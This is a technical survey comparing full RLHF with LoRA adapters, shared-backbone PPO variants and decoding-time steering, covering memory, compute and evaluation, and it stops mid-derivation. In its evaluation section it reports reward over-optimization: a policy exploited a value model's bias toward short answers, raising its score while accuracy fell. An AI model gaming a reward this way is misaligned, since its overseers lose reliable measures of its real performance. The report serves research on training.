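# Parameter-efficient alignment of language models: adapters, proxies and decoding-time steering compared with full RLHF

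## What full RLHF does, what it costs, and how cheaper methods are judged

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Full fine-tuning can change every weight of the language model, which takes a great deal of hardware because modern models have billions of weights. Cheaper methods add a small set of trained parameters (an adapter) to a frozen model, or use decoding-time steering, which leaves the large model's weights alone and changes which tokens or responses it produces, sometimes with the help of a small trained model (a proxy).

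### Writing one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the logits to probabilities, samples one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as a decision process of the kind reinforcement learning handles, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The effect of each action is fully predictable because the token is added to the end of the text, so choosing "is" after "The color of the sky" always gives "The color of the sky is". But the process has no built-in reward. The rules of Go determine who wins, but no rule determines which of two replies to a question is better, so the reward has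 to come from data.

Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example of output from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model trained only to predict text. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model began with the right answer, George W. Bush, but continued with irrelevant text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the place of the year 2009 in the Gregorian calendar.

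### The pipeline and its four models

Much later work follows the recipe of InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, using about 13,000 training prompts. The model from this supervised stage usually becomes the reference model, from which later training should not drift too far. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, using 33,000 prompts. In the last stage, the language model answered 31,000 unlabeled prompts. The reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning raised the probability of high-scoring answers.

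The reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, its training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The difference between two rewards is therefore the log odds that a person prefers the first response. A lead of one point means a 73 percent chance. As it happens, the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, so the signal was noisy before any model learned from it.

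The classic algorithm for the last stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which needs four models. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists them as the language model in training (the policy), a value model trained alongside it, a frozen reward model and a frozen reference model. In each round, the policy generates a batch of responses. The reward model scores each finished response, and the algorithm subtracts a penalty based on how far the policy's token probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The value model predicts, at every token, how well the response will turn out. The update makes tokens more likely when the outcome beats the prediction and less likely when it falls short. PPO also clips its updates, so a token stops contributing once its probability has moved by a set fraction (commonly 20 percent) in the wanted direction.

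The value model is an obvious thing to cut, because it is a second large model to train and is discarded when training ends. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without it. The policy generates a group of answers to each question, 64 in that work, and the group's average reward replaces the value model's prediction. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the answer gets the same advantage. This saves memory, but as Lambert points out, GRPO often needs far more samples per prompt, so extra generation time offsets some of the saving.

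### The distribution that RLHF aims at

PPO and GRPO are procedures. The goal behind them fits on one line:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward of the trained model $\pi$, and the second is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's own responses. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the output from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

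This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives only two responses to a prompt, a poor one with probability 0.8 and reward 0, and a good one with probability 0.2 and reward 1. With β = 0.5, the multipliers are 1 and exp(2), or about 7.39, so the products are 0.8 and about 1.48. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.35 for the poor response and 0.65 for the good one.

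Giving the good response with probability 0.65 scores about 0.41, which is better than either extreme. Leaving the model as it was gives an expected reward of 0.2 and no penalty, for a total of 0.2. Always giving the good response raises the reward to 1 but adds a penalty of 0.80, for a total just under 0.2. In general, the objective for any candidate distribution $q$ equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Since a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, $\pi^*$ is the unique maximum. This result is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects it to the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution of statistical physics and to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007.

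A small β permits large changes. The good response in the example would rise from 20 percent to more than 99.9 percent at β = 0.1, but only to about 23 percent at β = 5. As β approaches zero, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring responses among those that the reference model can produce. That condition matters in practice because, although every sequence of tokens has some probability under the reference model, it can be astronomically small. Suppose a response is a trillion times rarer than the usual one and scores one reward point higher. At β = 0.5, the reweighting makes it about seven times likelier relative to the usual one, which is still too rare to notice. β would have to drop to roughly 0.036 for the two to be equally likely, and that setting would amplify errors in the reward model just as strongly.

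*DeepSeekMath* provides some experimental support for this picture of RL as reweighting. Reinforcement learning made the majority-vote answer among several samples more likely to be correct, but did not raise the chance that at least one sample was correct. Apparently the model could already produce the correct answers, and training made them more frequent. The result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model on two mathematics benchmarks, so it may not generalize.

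The formula is exact but nobody can use it directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. PPO gets at the solution by sampling. Rafailov and colleagues found another way around. They solved the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the troublesome $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself. Write $s(y)$ for the value of $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at a response $y$, which grows as training makes that response likelier. The loss is then

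$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big).$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs like an ordinary classifier, with no separate reward model, no value model and no sampling during training. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that it matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing and single-turn dialogue. Its drawback is that the pairs are normally fixed in advance, so the training data do not keep up with the model as it changes. *DeepSeekMath* reports related evidence from a simpler method. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers worked clearly better late in training when the answers came from the current model rather than the starting one.

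### The same solution, token by token

A language model picks tokens, and a score for the finished response leaves open what the third word should be. The missing piece is the prefix value. For a partly written response it is

$$V = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(r/\beta)\big],$$

where the expectation runs over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the response. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) gives exactly this definition under the name of soft value. With it, the solution splits into single steps: multiply the reference model's probability for each candidate token by exp(V/β), using the V of the prefix that the token would create, and rescale. In terms of logits, add V/β to each. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, include a proof that drawing tokens in this way yields the same distribution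 over whole responses as the formula above. It is an exact restatement.

Because of the exponential inside V, two prefixes with the same average reward can have different values. Suppose tokens A and B are equally likely under the reference model. After A, the response gets reward 1 half the time and 0 half the time, while after B it always gets 0.5. At β = 0.5, the prefix value is about 0.72 for A and 0.5 for B, and A's probability rises to about 0.61. A is favored because the same reweighting will later favor its good endings over its bad ones. A method that scores prefixes by average reward would treat the two as equal, so it would aim at a slightly different target.

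Computing V exactly would mean following every continuation to its end, so every practical method is an approximation. Adapters and full fine-tuning both approximate the solution by training weights, though adapters train fewer of them. Steering methods approximate it during generation, by estimating V or a substitute for it. Best-of-N generates several complete responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, so it doesn't need to evaluate prefixes. Cohen and colleagues use a very simple approximation, adding one fixed vector to the logits at every step. This is exact only if each token needs the same correction in every context, up to a constant, which will rarely be true because a word's value depends on the words before it.

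Full RLHF also only approximates $\pi^*$, since PPO stops after some number of noisy updates and isn't guaranteed to reach it. This seems to be the best theoretical reason to take methods that use less compute seriously, because changing all the weights is only one way to approximate $\pi^*$. How close each method gets has to be measured experimentally.

### Memory

Training a parameter takes much more memory than using it. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting very large models into memory, gives the standard breakdown for mixed-precision training with Adam, the usual optimizer. Each trained parameter needs 16 bytes: 2 for its 16-bit weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 4 for each of the two running averages that Adam maintains. A frozen parameter needs only the 2 bytes for its weight. The rule is still used, for instance in *Placement Semantics for Distributed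 Deep Learning* (2026).

For a 7B model, training takes 112 GB and holding a frozen copy takes 14 GB. The totals below assume that all the models are 7B.

| Method | In training | Frozen | Memory before activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy, value model | reference model, reward model | 252 GB |
| GRPO | policy | reference model, reward model | 140 GB |
| DPO | policy | reference model | 126 GB |
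| Ordinary use | none | the model itself | 14 GB |

Training also has to store activations, the intermediate results of the computation, which take more memory as the responses get longer or more numerous. PPO at this size needs at least four 80 GB GPUs, while inference needs one. The four models can differ in size. InstructGPT paired a 175B policy with a 6B reward model, partly to save compute and partly because training a 175B reward model could be unstable.

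In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) froze the value model in a PPO run with 4B models spread over eight GPUs. The rule predicts that this saves 7.0 GB per GPU. They measured a saving of 9.4 GB, and the extra 2.4 GB came from activations that the value model no longer had to store.

### Five costs that are easy to confuse

Papers on parameter-efficient alignment often lead with the number of trained parameters. This number determines the size of the file stored for each version of the model, but little else. Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran the RL stage with LoRA, an adapter that represents each weight change as a product of two thin matrices. On text tasks they trained less than 0.1 percent of the parameters, but peak memory fell only to between 74 and 80 percent of what full fine-tuning used.

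Training memory is thus a separate requirement. By the 16-byte rule, PPO with tiny adapters on four 7B models should need little more than 56 GB, less than a quarter of the full figure. Frozen models still take up memory, as do activations and the sampling of responses, which adapters do little to reduce. Published memory figures can mislead. *Proxy-RLHF* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) lists 198.87 GB for RLHF on a 7B model, 100.41 GB for DPO and 0.5 GB for its own small proxy. The first two figures almost exactly match 16 bytes times the trained parameters, which suggests that they leave out the frozen models. Training the proxy also requires the 7B model it steers, which alone takes about 13 GB.

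Li and colleagues measure training compute in units of P times T, for a model of P parameters and a batch of T tokens. A forward pass takes about 2PT, and a forward and backward pass together take about 6PT. Excluding generation, their PPO step takes 16PT: 6 to update the policy, 6 to update the value model, and 2 for each of two forward passes. A typical step took 582 seconds, of which 181 went on generating responses, 160 on the policy and 151 on the value model. Their runs checked mathematical answers automatically and used no KL penalty, so they didn't run a reward model or reference model, as standard RLHF does. Adapters don't speed up generation, which probably explains why Sidahmed and colleagues saw reward-model training speed up by as much as 1.9 times but the RL stage by at most 1.3 times.

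A project also uses much more compute than a single run. Lambert estimates that developing a training recipe takes 10 to 100 times the compute of the final few runs. For Olmo 3, an open model, the DPO learning-rate sweep took about 18 hours on 64 GPUs per job, and the longest RL run was extended by 21 days on 224 GPUs. That run used automatically checkable rewards instead of human preferences, but the training setup is much the same. A method that saves a little compute per run can therefore save a lot over a whole project.

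Methods also differ in how much compute they add per generated token. A fully fine-tuned model takes the same compute to run as the original, and so does a LoRA model once the adapter is merged into the weights. Decoding-time steering adds compute at every token for as long as the model is in service, so a method that takes almost no compute to set up can use more in total than fine-tuning under heavy use.

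Finally, methods differ in the access they need. Full fine-tuning and adapters require the model's weights and the ability to compute gradients through them. Cohen and colleagues consider a customer who reaches the model only through a provider's interface, and so cannot train it this way and can use only the controls the provider exposes. Some steering methods need more access than that. The proxy of Zhu and colleagues leaves the large model's weights unchanged but reads its internal states, which commercial interfaces typically do not expose.

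### Measuring whether it worked

The easiest measure of alignment quality to obtain is the reward score, the average score that the reward model gives a method's responses. It is also the easiest to inflate, because the methods being compared were built to raise it. Raising the score until true quality falls is called over-optimization. Li and colleagues demonstrated it with a value model that predicted correct mathematical answers very well but had a mild bias toward short ones. When they rewarded a policy with the model's raw score, responses shrank by 73 percent within 100 steps. The average score had exceeded the true rate of correct answers by 0.19, and this gap grew to 0.70, while accuracy on held-out problems fell by 17 points. By step 230, accuracy was down 32 points. Judged by the score alone, training would have looked successful. Reward models of human preference can be far weaker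 than this value model. The one Zhu and colleagues used picked the preferred response in 62 percent of test pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

A judged win rate is harder to game. A person or a strong language model sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the win rate is the share of prompts on which a method beats some baseline. Language-model judges have biases, and the order of the two responses can sway them. Sidahmed and colleagues therefore asked their judge twice, once in each order, and counted a win only when the two verdicts agreed, though they checked the judge against human opinion on just 50 samples. Length bias is harder to remove. Preference training tends to make answers longer, and judges tend to prefer longer answers, so AlpacaEval and WildBench, two widely used tests, now correct for length. Scores also vary between runs.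 In data from Olmo 3 that Lambert reproduces, repeated runs of the same model on AlpacaEval 3 had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, so a lead of a point or two for one method over another may be noise.

Safety needs two measures: how often the model refuses, or otherwise answers harmlessly, when a request is dangerous, and how often it refuses a harmless request, known as over-refusal. Either is of little use alone, because a model that refused every request would have a perfect safety record. Sidahmed and colleagues had their judge label each response as harmless or not. After full RL, the smallest and largest of their three PaLM 2 models both reached 96.6 percent, although in summarizing Reddit posts those sizes won 48 and 87 percent of comparisons, respectively. The harmlessness rate therefore reveals little about how useful the safe answers were.

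Retained capability is what the model can still do after training in areas the training did not target, such as general knowledge, mathematics or code. InstructGPT got worse on public language benchmarks during RL, so OpenAI mixed some of the original pretraining objective back in to counter the losses. Researchers usually check for such losses by running standard benchmarks before and after training. Several of these benchmarks are very stable (the knowledge test MMLU has a standard deviation of 0.22 points in the Olmo 3 data), and Lambert treats a sudden fall of 10 to 20 points as a sign that something in the training setup is broken. But he also notes that scores on knowledge-heavy tests are hard to change with this kind of training, so an unchanged MMLU score is weak evidence that nothing else got worse.

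All of these measures depend on the baseline a method is compared with, and full RLHF is expensive enough that some researchers leave it out. *Efficient RLHF* aims to reduce PPO's memory use but ran no experiments with full fine-tuning, citing its "extreme cost". Its comparisons use PPO with LoRA instead.

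## Training a low-rank adapter instead of all the weights

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for fine-tuning with few trained parameters. In RLHF, it can replace full fine-tuning while the reward model, the KL penalty and the training algorithm stay the same. That should make the two methods easy to compare, but few researchers have run both.

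### The correction and its size

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large weight matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. LoRA replaces a matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, then $B$ is $m$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $n$, so $BA$ has the same shape as $W$. Only $A$ and $B$ change during training. The rank $r$ is usually small, such as 8 or 16, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Dividing by $r$ keeps the best learning rate (the size of each training step) nearly the same at every rank, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines.

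Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix trains 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter trains 131,072, about 0.8 percent as many, split equally between $A$ and $B$. For an $m$ by $n$ matrix, a rank-$r$ adapter trains $(m+n)r$ numbers instead of $mn$. However, a rank-16 correction depends on only 16 independent directions in the matrix's input and can change its output along only 16, whereas full fine-tuning can use all 4,096.

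Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. $BA$ is then zero, so the adapted model starts identical to the reference model and its KL penalty is zero. If both matrices started at zero, neither would change, because each one's gradient contains the other as a factor. With zeros only in $B$, the first step changes $B$, and changes to $A$ begin to affect the model as $B$ grows.

After training, the adapter can be merged into the model by adding $(\alpha/r)BA$ to $W$ once. The merged model has the same shape as the original and takes no longer to run. Prompt tuning, another parameter-efficient method, can't be merged this way because it trains extra vectors that the model has to process along with every input.

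Li, Zhang and Giannakis cite a 37.7-million-parameter adapter for GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) that cut training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. The frozen weights alone take 350 GB at two bytes each, so a smaller adapter would have saved almost no additional memory.

### One frozen model in several roles

With LoRA, PPO's policy and reference model differ only by the adapter, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model and its copied weights never change. *Efficient RLHF* therefore keeps one copy of those weights and turns the adapter on for the policy and off for the reference model. The value model usually starts as a copy of the reward model, so these two can share one copy in the same way. This left two large models in memory instead of four and cut memory use by about 20 percent with no loss of quality.

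The same researchers then reduced the two to one, in a design they call Hydra-PPO. Before any reinforcement learning, they trained a single model with two outputs, one for the next token and one for a reward score. The loss was the ordinary next-token loss on the preferred response plus 0.1 times the reward model's loss on the pair. They then froze this model and added two adapters:

| Role | Adapter switched on | Output used |
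|---|---|---|
| Policy | policy adapter | next token |
| Reference model | none | next token |
| Value model | value adapter | score |
| Reward model | none | score |

On LLaMA 7B, the models took up 53.2 GB per GPU with four separate backbones (about what four frozen 7B models should need) and 15.9 GB with one. Total memory use hardly changed because the researchers used the freed memory for activations, processing four samples at a time instead of one. The time per sample fell from 18.75 seconds to 6.47 seconds.

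On LLaMA 7B, with GPT-4 as judge, Hydra-PPO had an expected win rate of 55.5 percent against the other methods tested, averaged over four datasets, compared with 50.7 for PPO with ordinary LoRA and 48.6 for the supervised model. On a 1.3B model, however, ordinary LoRA did better, with 56.6 percent to Hydra-PPO's 52.3. The researchers suspect that a model that small has difficulty generating and scoring text at the same time. Having the policy and value model also share one adapter gave worse results at both sizes, and on LLaMA 7B it lowered the win rate to 46.5 percent, below the supervised model.

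Sharing one backbone across all the models also requires the reward model to be the same size as the policy and the supervised data to come as preference pairs. A developer who wants a smaller reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, can still share the backbone between policy and reference. DPO can use the same arrangement. On a 7B model, an adapter with a shared backbone cuts the memory needed, excluding activations, from 126 GB to little more than 14 GB.

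### A third less arithmetic, and a smaller saving overall

LoRA also cuts the arithmetic of a training step, by an amount that Thinking Machines derive for a square $N$ by $N$ matrix and a single token. Full fine-tuning does three things with the matrix, and each takes $N^2$ multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition):

1. The forward pass multiplies the input by $W$.
2. The backward pass multiplies the incoming gradient by the transpose of $W$, so that earlier layers can learn.
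3. The backward pass also computes the gradient of $W$ itself.

The total is $3N^2$. LoRA still needs the first two operations, because signals have to pass through the frozen matrix in both directions. It skips the third, since $W$ doesn't change. $A$ and $B$ each have $Nr$ entries and need all three operations, which adds $3Nr$ for each. The total is

$$2N^2 + 6Nr,$$

and dividing by $3N^2$ gives a ratio of $2/3 + 2r/N$. With $N = 4096$ and $r = 16$, LoRA needs 67.4 percent of the arithmetic. The saving would disappear at a rank of $N/6$, here about 683, far above the ranks in common use. The derivation leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another. That part has no weights and costs the same under both methods, so the true saving is somewhat smaller, especially on long texts.

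In reinforcement learning, this saving applies only to the updates, since generating and scoring responses takes as long as before. In the 4B PPO run described earlier, a typical step took 582 seconds, of which 311 were spent updating the policy and value models. Cutting that update time by a third would save about 104 seconds and make the whole step 1.2 times as fast. The LoRA run in *Efficient RLHF* spent 17.23 seconds per sample on inference and 1.52 on updates, so eliminating update time entirely would have saved only 8 percent. That run is an extreme case because memory limited it to one sample at a time, which makes generation very inefficient. Still, it suggests that the larger gain in speed comes indirectly, from using the freed memory for bigger batches.

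LoRA does not always speed up training. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on an H100 GPU and saw no reduction in training time with LoRA. Memory was not the bottleneck for a model that small.

### Google's comparison with full RLHF

In the broadest direct comparison, from 2024, Sidahmed and colleagues at Google trained three sizes of PaLM 2 (XXS, XS and S) and the vision-language model Gemini Pro on six datasets, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA. They put adapters only on the attention matrices, which control how the model draws on earlier tokens. They used the same reward model for every run on a given dataset, so that any differences would come only from the policy training. They trained the policies using a version of REINFORCE, a simpler relative of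 PPO, with a value model. A larger PaLM 2 judged the text and phone-control results.

The results below are for PaLM 2 S, except those for image questions, which are for Gemini Pro. The memory figures are LoRA's peak memory use as a share of full fine-tuning's.

| Task and measure | Full | LoRA, best rank | LoRA, rank 16 | Memory | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies, harmless share | 96.6% | 98.2% | 96.4% | 80% | 1.3× |
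| Helpful replies, win rate | 63.0% | 61.3% | 61.3% | 75% | 1.15× |
| Reddit summaries, win rate | 87% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 75% | 1.15× |
| Message summaries, win rate | 73.2% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 80% | 1.05× |
| Phone control, accuracy | 81.6% | 86.4% | 86.4% | 74% | 1.2× |
| Image questions, gain over supervised model | 5.5 points | 3.9 points | 3.1 points | 74% | 1.24× |

Sidahmed and colleagues conclude that LoRA performs on par with full RLHF, which seems right for the larger PaLM 2 model. Their headline figures slightly favor LoRA because they use the best of several ranks for each task, while full fine-tuning has only one setting. But fixing the rank at 16 changes only one of the five PaLM 2 results, lowering harmlessness from 98.2 percent (at rank 1) to 96.4 percent. Both methods also did much better than the supervised model, which gave harmless replies 75.5 percent of the time. The speed-ups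 are close to the 1.2 estimated above, and they apply to whole runs because LoRA needed about as many steps as full fine-tuning.

Image questions are the exception, with LoRA delivering only about 70 percent of the gain from full fine-tuning. The reason may be that Google adapted only the attention matrices, rather than that the adapters were low-rank. In later experiments on other tasks, Thinking Machines found that attention-only adapters learn less than adapters on the feed-forward layers, which contain most of the parameters.

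LoRA did worst with the smallest model, PaLM 2 XXS. On Reddit summaries, this model won 48.4 percent of comparisons after full fine-tuning and 31.7 percent after LoRA, while the supervised model won 16.0 percent. Sidahmed and colleagues describe LoRA as falling "marginally short" at this size, which fits the other tasks, where the two methods were within three points of each other, but not a gap of nearly 17 points. They infer that LoRA gets closer to full fine-tuning as models grow. They may be right, but on phone control with the middle-sized model, LoRA won by 17 points (69.4 to 52.4), and that result isn't good evidence that adapters are far better than full fine-tuning. With one figure per setting, gaps this large in both directions suggest that some of the runs went badly.

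The study is also inconsistent about whether rank matters. The researchers write in the text that LoRA policies improve as the rank increases, but in the caption to the same results they report no significant variation with rank. For PaLM 2 S, rank 16 had the best score on every task except harmlessness. The clearest trend was in phone control, where accuracy rose from 77.7 percent at rank 1, no better than the supervised model, to 84.5, 85.4 and 86.4 percent at ranks 4, 8 and 16. On the other four tasks, scores moved up and down by a few points, which could be noise.

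Reward models gained more from LoRA, which cut their peak memory to between 43 and 74 percent of what full fine-tuning used. With PaLM 2 S, LoRA was more accurate than full fine-tuning on harmlessness (78.7 versus 76.6 percent) and less accurate on helpfulness (82.2 versus 83.2 percent). *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares the two methods on a related problem, training classifiers to flag unsafe prompts, with several random seeds and a search for good learning rates. Its results are less favorable to LoRA. Full fine-tuning was ahead by 0.7 to 1.5 points in balanced accuracy with 4,000 training examples, and by 2.0 to 2.8 points with the largest training set. The gap vanished when the model had to write out a reason along with its verdict, but a standard reward model only produces a score. LoRA reward models may therefore fall slightly behind as preference datasets grow.

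### LLaMA 7B and the KL penalty

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, ran PPO with LoRA on LLaMA 7B using AlpacaFarm, an open toolkit for RLHF research. Full PPO on this model in AlpacaFarm needs eight 80 GB GPUs. With rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices, totaling 16.7 million trained parameters, they needed two GPUs and about 10 hours.

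Sun and colleagues measured win rates against text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, on 805 instructions, with a pool of language models as judges. The supervised model won 37.0 percent, AlpacaFarm's fully fine-tuned PPO model 46.7 and the LoRA model 47.5. The scaling constant $\alpha$ mattered far more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Setting it to 1 instead of 64 lowered the win rate by about six points. Sun and colleagues had downloaded the fully fine-tuned model because they couldn't afford to train one, and it had trained for the equivalent of 40 of their steps, while their LoRA model had trained for 100. Still, AlpacaFarm's developers had picked their model by its win rate, so it was probably near its best.

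More surprisingly, the LoRA model won slightly more often without the KL penalty (48.2 percent) than with it. Replacing the penalty's distance measure with the Jensen-Shannon divergence gave the best result, 49.8 percent. Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA itself acts as a restraint, because most of the model cannot change. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites related evidence from instruction tuning, where LoRA shifted the model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning did.

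But the experiment lacks its most important control, a full fine-tuning run without the penalty, which Sun and colleagues say they did not have the hardware for. Perhaps full fine-tuning would also have worked without the penalty, at least for 100 steps. And LoRA did not keep the model close to the reference. By step 180, the KL divergence was six times as high without the penalty as with the standard one. Win rates were highest when the divergence was between about 0.05 and 0.12 per token, and they fell beyond that. So stopping early seems to have protected these runs at least as much as the adapter did. Dropping the penalty also saves less than it might appear to, since a shared backbone already provides the reference model without using extra memory.

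LoRA was more factually accurate than full fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues had each model write biographies of 183 people and measured the share of individual claims that were correct. That share was 39.7 percent for the supervised model, 39.4 for LoRA and 34.5 for the fully fine-tuned model. The length of the biographies can't fully explain the gap. The fully fine-tuned model made 37 claims per biography against LoRA's 27, and so had more chances to get obscure details wrong, but the LoRA model trained without a KL penalty made 34 and still got 38.4 percent of them right.

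### Preference pairs and judge scores

The published comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning under DPO are small. *BA-DPO* (2026), which proposes a way to remove bias that DPO amplifies, includes one on a 0.5B model. With a rank-32 adapter and ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on every measure, including two measures of the amplified bias, which reached 0.95 and 0.99 with LoRA and 0.96 and 0.99 with full fine-tuning. This was one run at one model size, but it suggests that using an adapter may not protect a model from bad preference data.

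After DPO on GPT-2, Feng and Yang measured 90.05 percent accuracy with full fine-tuning and 88.48 percent with LoRA. The task was to detect whether two questions mean the same thing, and each preference pair was just the right label and the wrong one, so the result is weak evidence about human preferences. The gap was already 2.2 percentage points after supervised training alone, and DPO narrowed it to 1.6.

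Studies of larger models tend to lack a full fine-tuning run for comparison. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports DPO results for four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, which were roughly the same at adapter ranks 16 and 64. The researchers wanted to add a few full fine-tuning runs but ran out of memory.

The most substantial recent comparison uses scores from language-model judges in place of human preferences. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a 4B model with GRPO to answer medical questions, while judges scored each answer against a list of criteria. They then tested the results on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark on which the untrained model scored 0.266:

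| Source of the reward | Full | LoRA, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.296 | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.317 | 0.295 |
| Two judges, ignoring answers on which they disagree | 0.330 | 0.295 |

Full fine-tuning improved with the better rewards and LoRA did not. LoRA's answers were also much shorter, averaging 1,629 characters against 3,869 for full fine-tuning when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. Full fine-tuning's advantage does not appear to come only from judges' bias toward longer answers. When Liu and colleagues added a length penalty to full fine-tuning with the same judge, the answers shrank to 1,815 characters and the score rose to 0.314, still above LoRA's.

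Liu and colleagues think the adapter was too small to make use of the better rewards. That seems doubtful after only 100 training steps and 6,400 scored answers. The adapter may instead have barely been trained. Its answers were almost exactly as long as the untrained model's (1,610 characters), its reward rose more slowly during training, and the published settings list the same learning rate for both methods. Thinking Machines found that LoRA does best with a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning. *AERO* (2026), which presents a method for RLHF with fewer preference labels, reports that LoRA produced little measurable improvement in an 8B model at the rate used for full fine-tuning of smaller models. The rate finally used was 40 times higher. Rerunning the medical experiment with a higher rate for LoRA would show which explanation is right.

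## How few trained parameters are enough

A poorly chosen learning rate can make an adapter look too small, as may have happened in the medical experiment. To avoid this, Thinking Machines tried several learning rates for full fine-tuning and for adapters at each rank tested, from 1 to 512, and compared the best runs. A rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics, but in supervised training low-rank adapters did so only until the data exceeded their capacity.

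### The best run at each rank

In its supervised experiments, Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on one instruction-following dataset and one reasoning dataset, and measured how well each model predicted the text of the answers. High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning improved along nearly the same curve. Lower-rank adapters followed that curve at first, then improved more slowly, with the slowdown coming sooner at lower ranks.

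Reinforcement learning showed no such effect. Thinking Machines trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and on MATH, a harder set, with a reward for each correct answer. LoRA at rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of such runs, and LoRA tolerated a wider range of learning rates. The researchers chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves mathematics, which makes it harder to see what RL adds. They then trained Qwen3 8B on DeepMath, a larger and harder dataset, and the curves for LoRA and full fine-tuning were again almost identical. With both methods, the model also learned to write longer reasoning, with backtracking and self-checks.

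These results depend on where the adapters go. An attention-only adapter of rank 256 learned less than a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward layers, although the two have about the same number of parameters (0.25 and 0.24 billion). The same pattern appeared in RL on MATH.

The tenfold higher learning rate mentioned earlier matters just as much. In a sweep over 14 models, the ratio was 9.8, and it may be closer to 15 in runs of under about 100 steps. Rank hardly affects the best learning rate, which changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512.

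In one supervised experiment, LoRA also performed worse than full fine-tuning with large batches, and raising the rank did not help. Both methods did best with small batches, so this may not matter much in practice.

### Counting bits

Thinking Machines expected rank 1 to be enough because of how little information RL provides. A supervised example gives the model a target for every token. In policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO, the model writes the response itself, and the only news from outside is the reward. The simplest update is

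$$G = S \cdot \mathrm{Adv},$$

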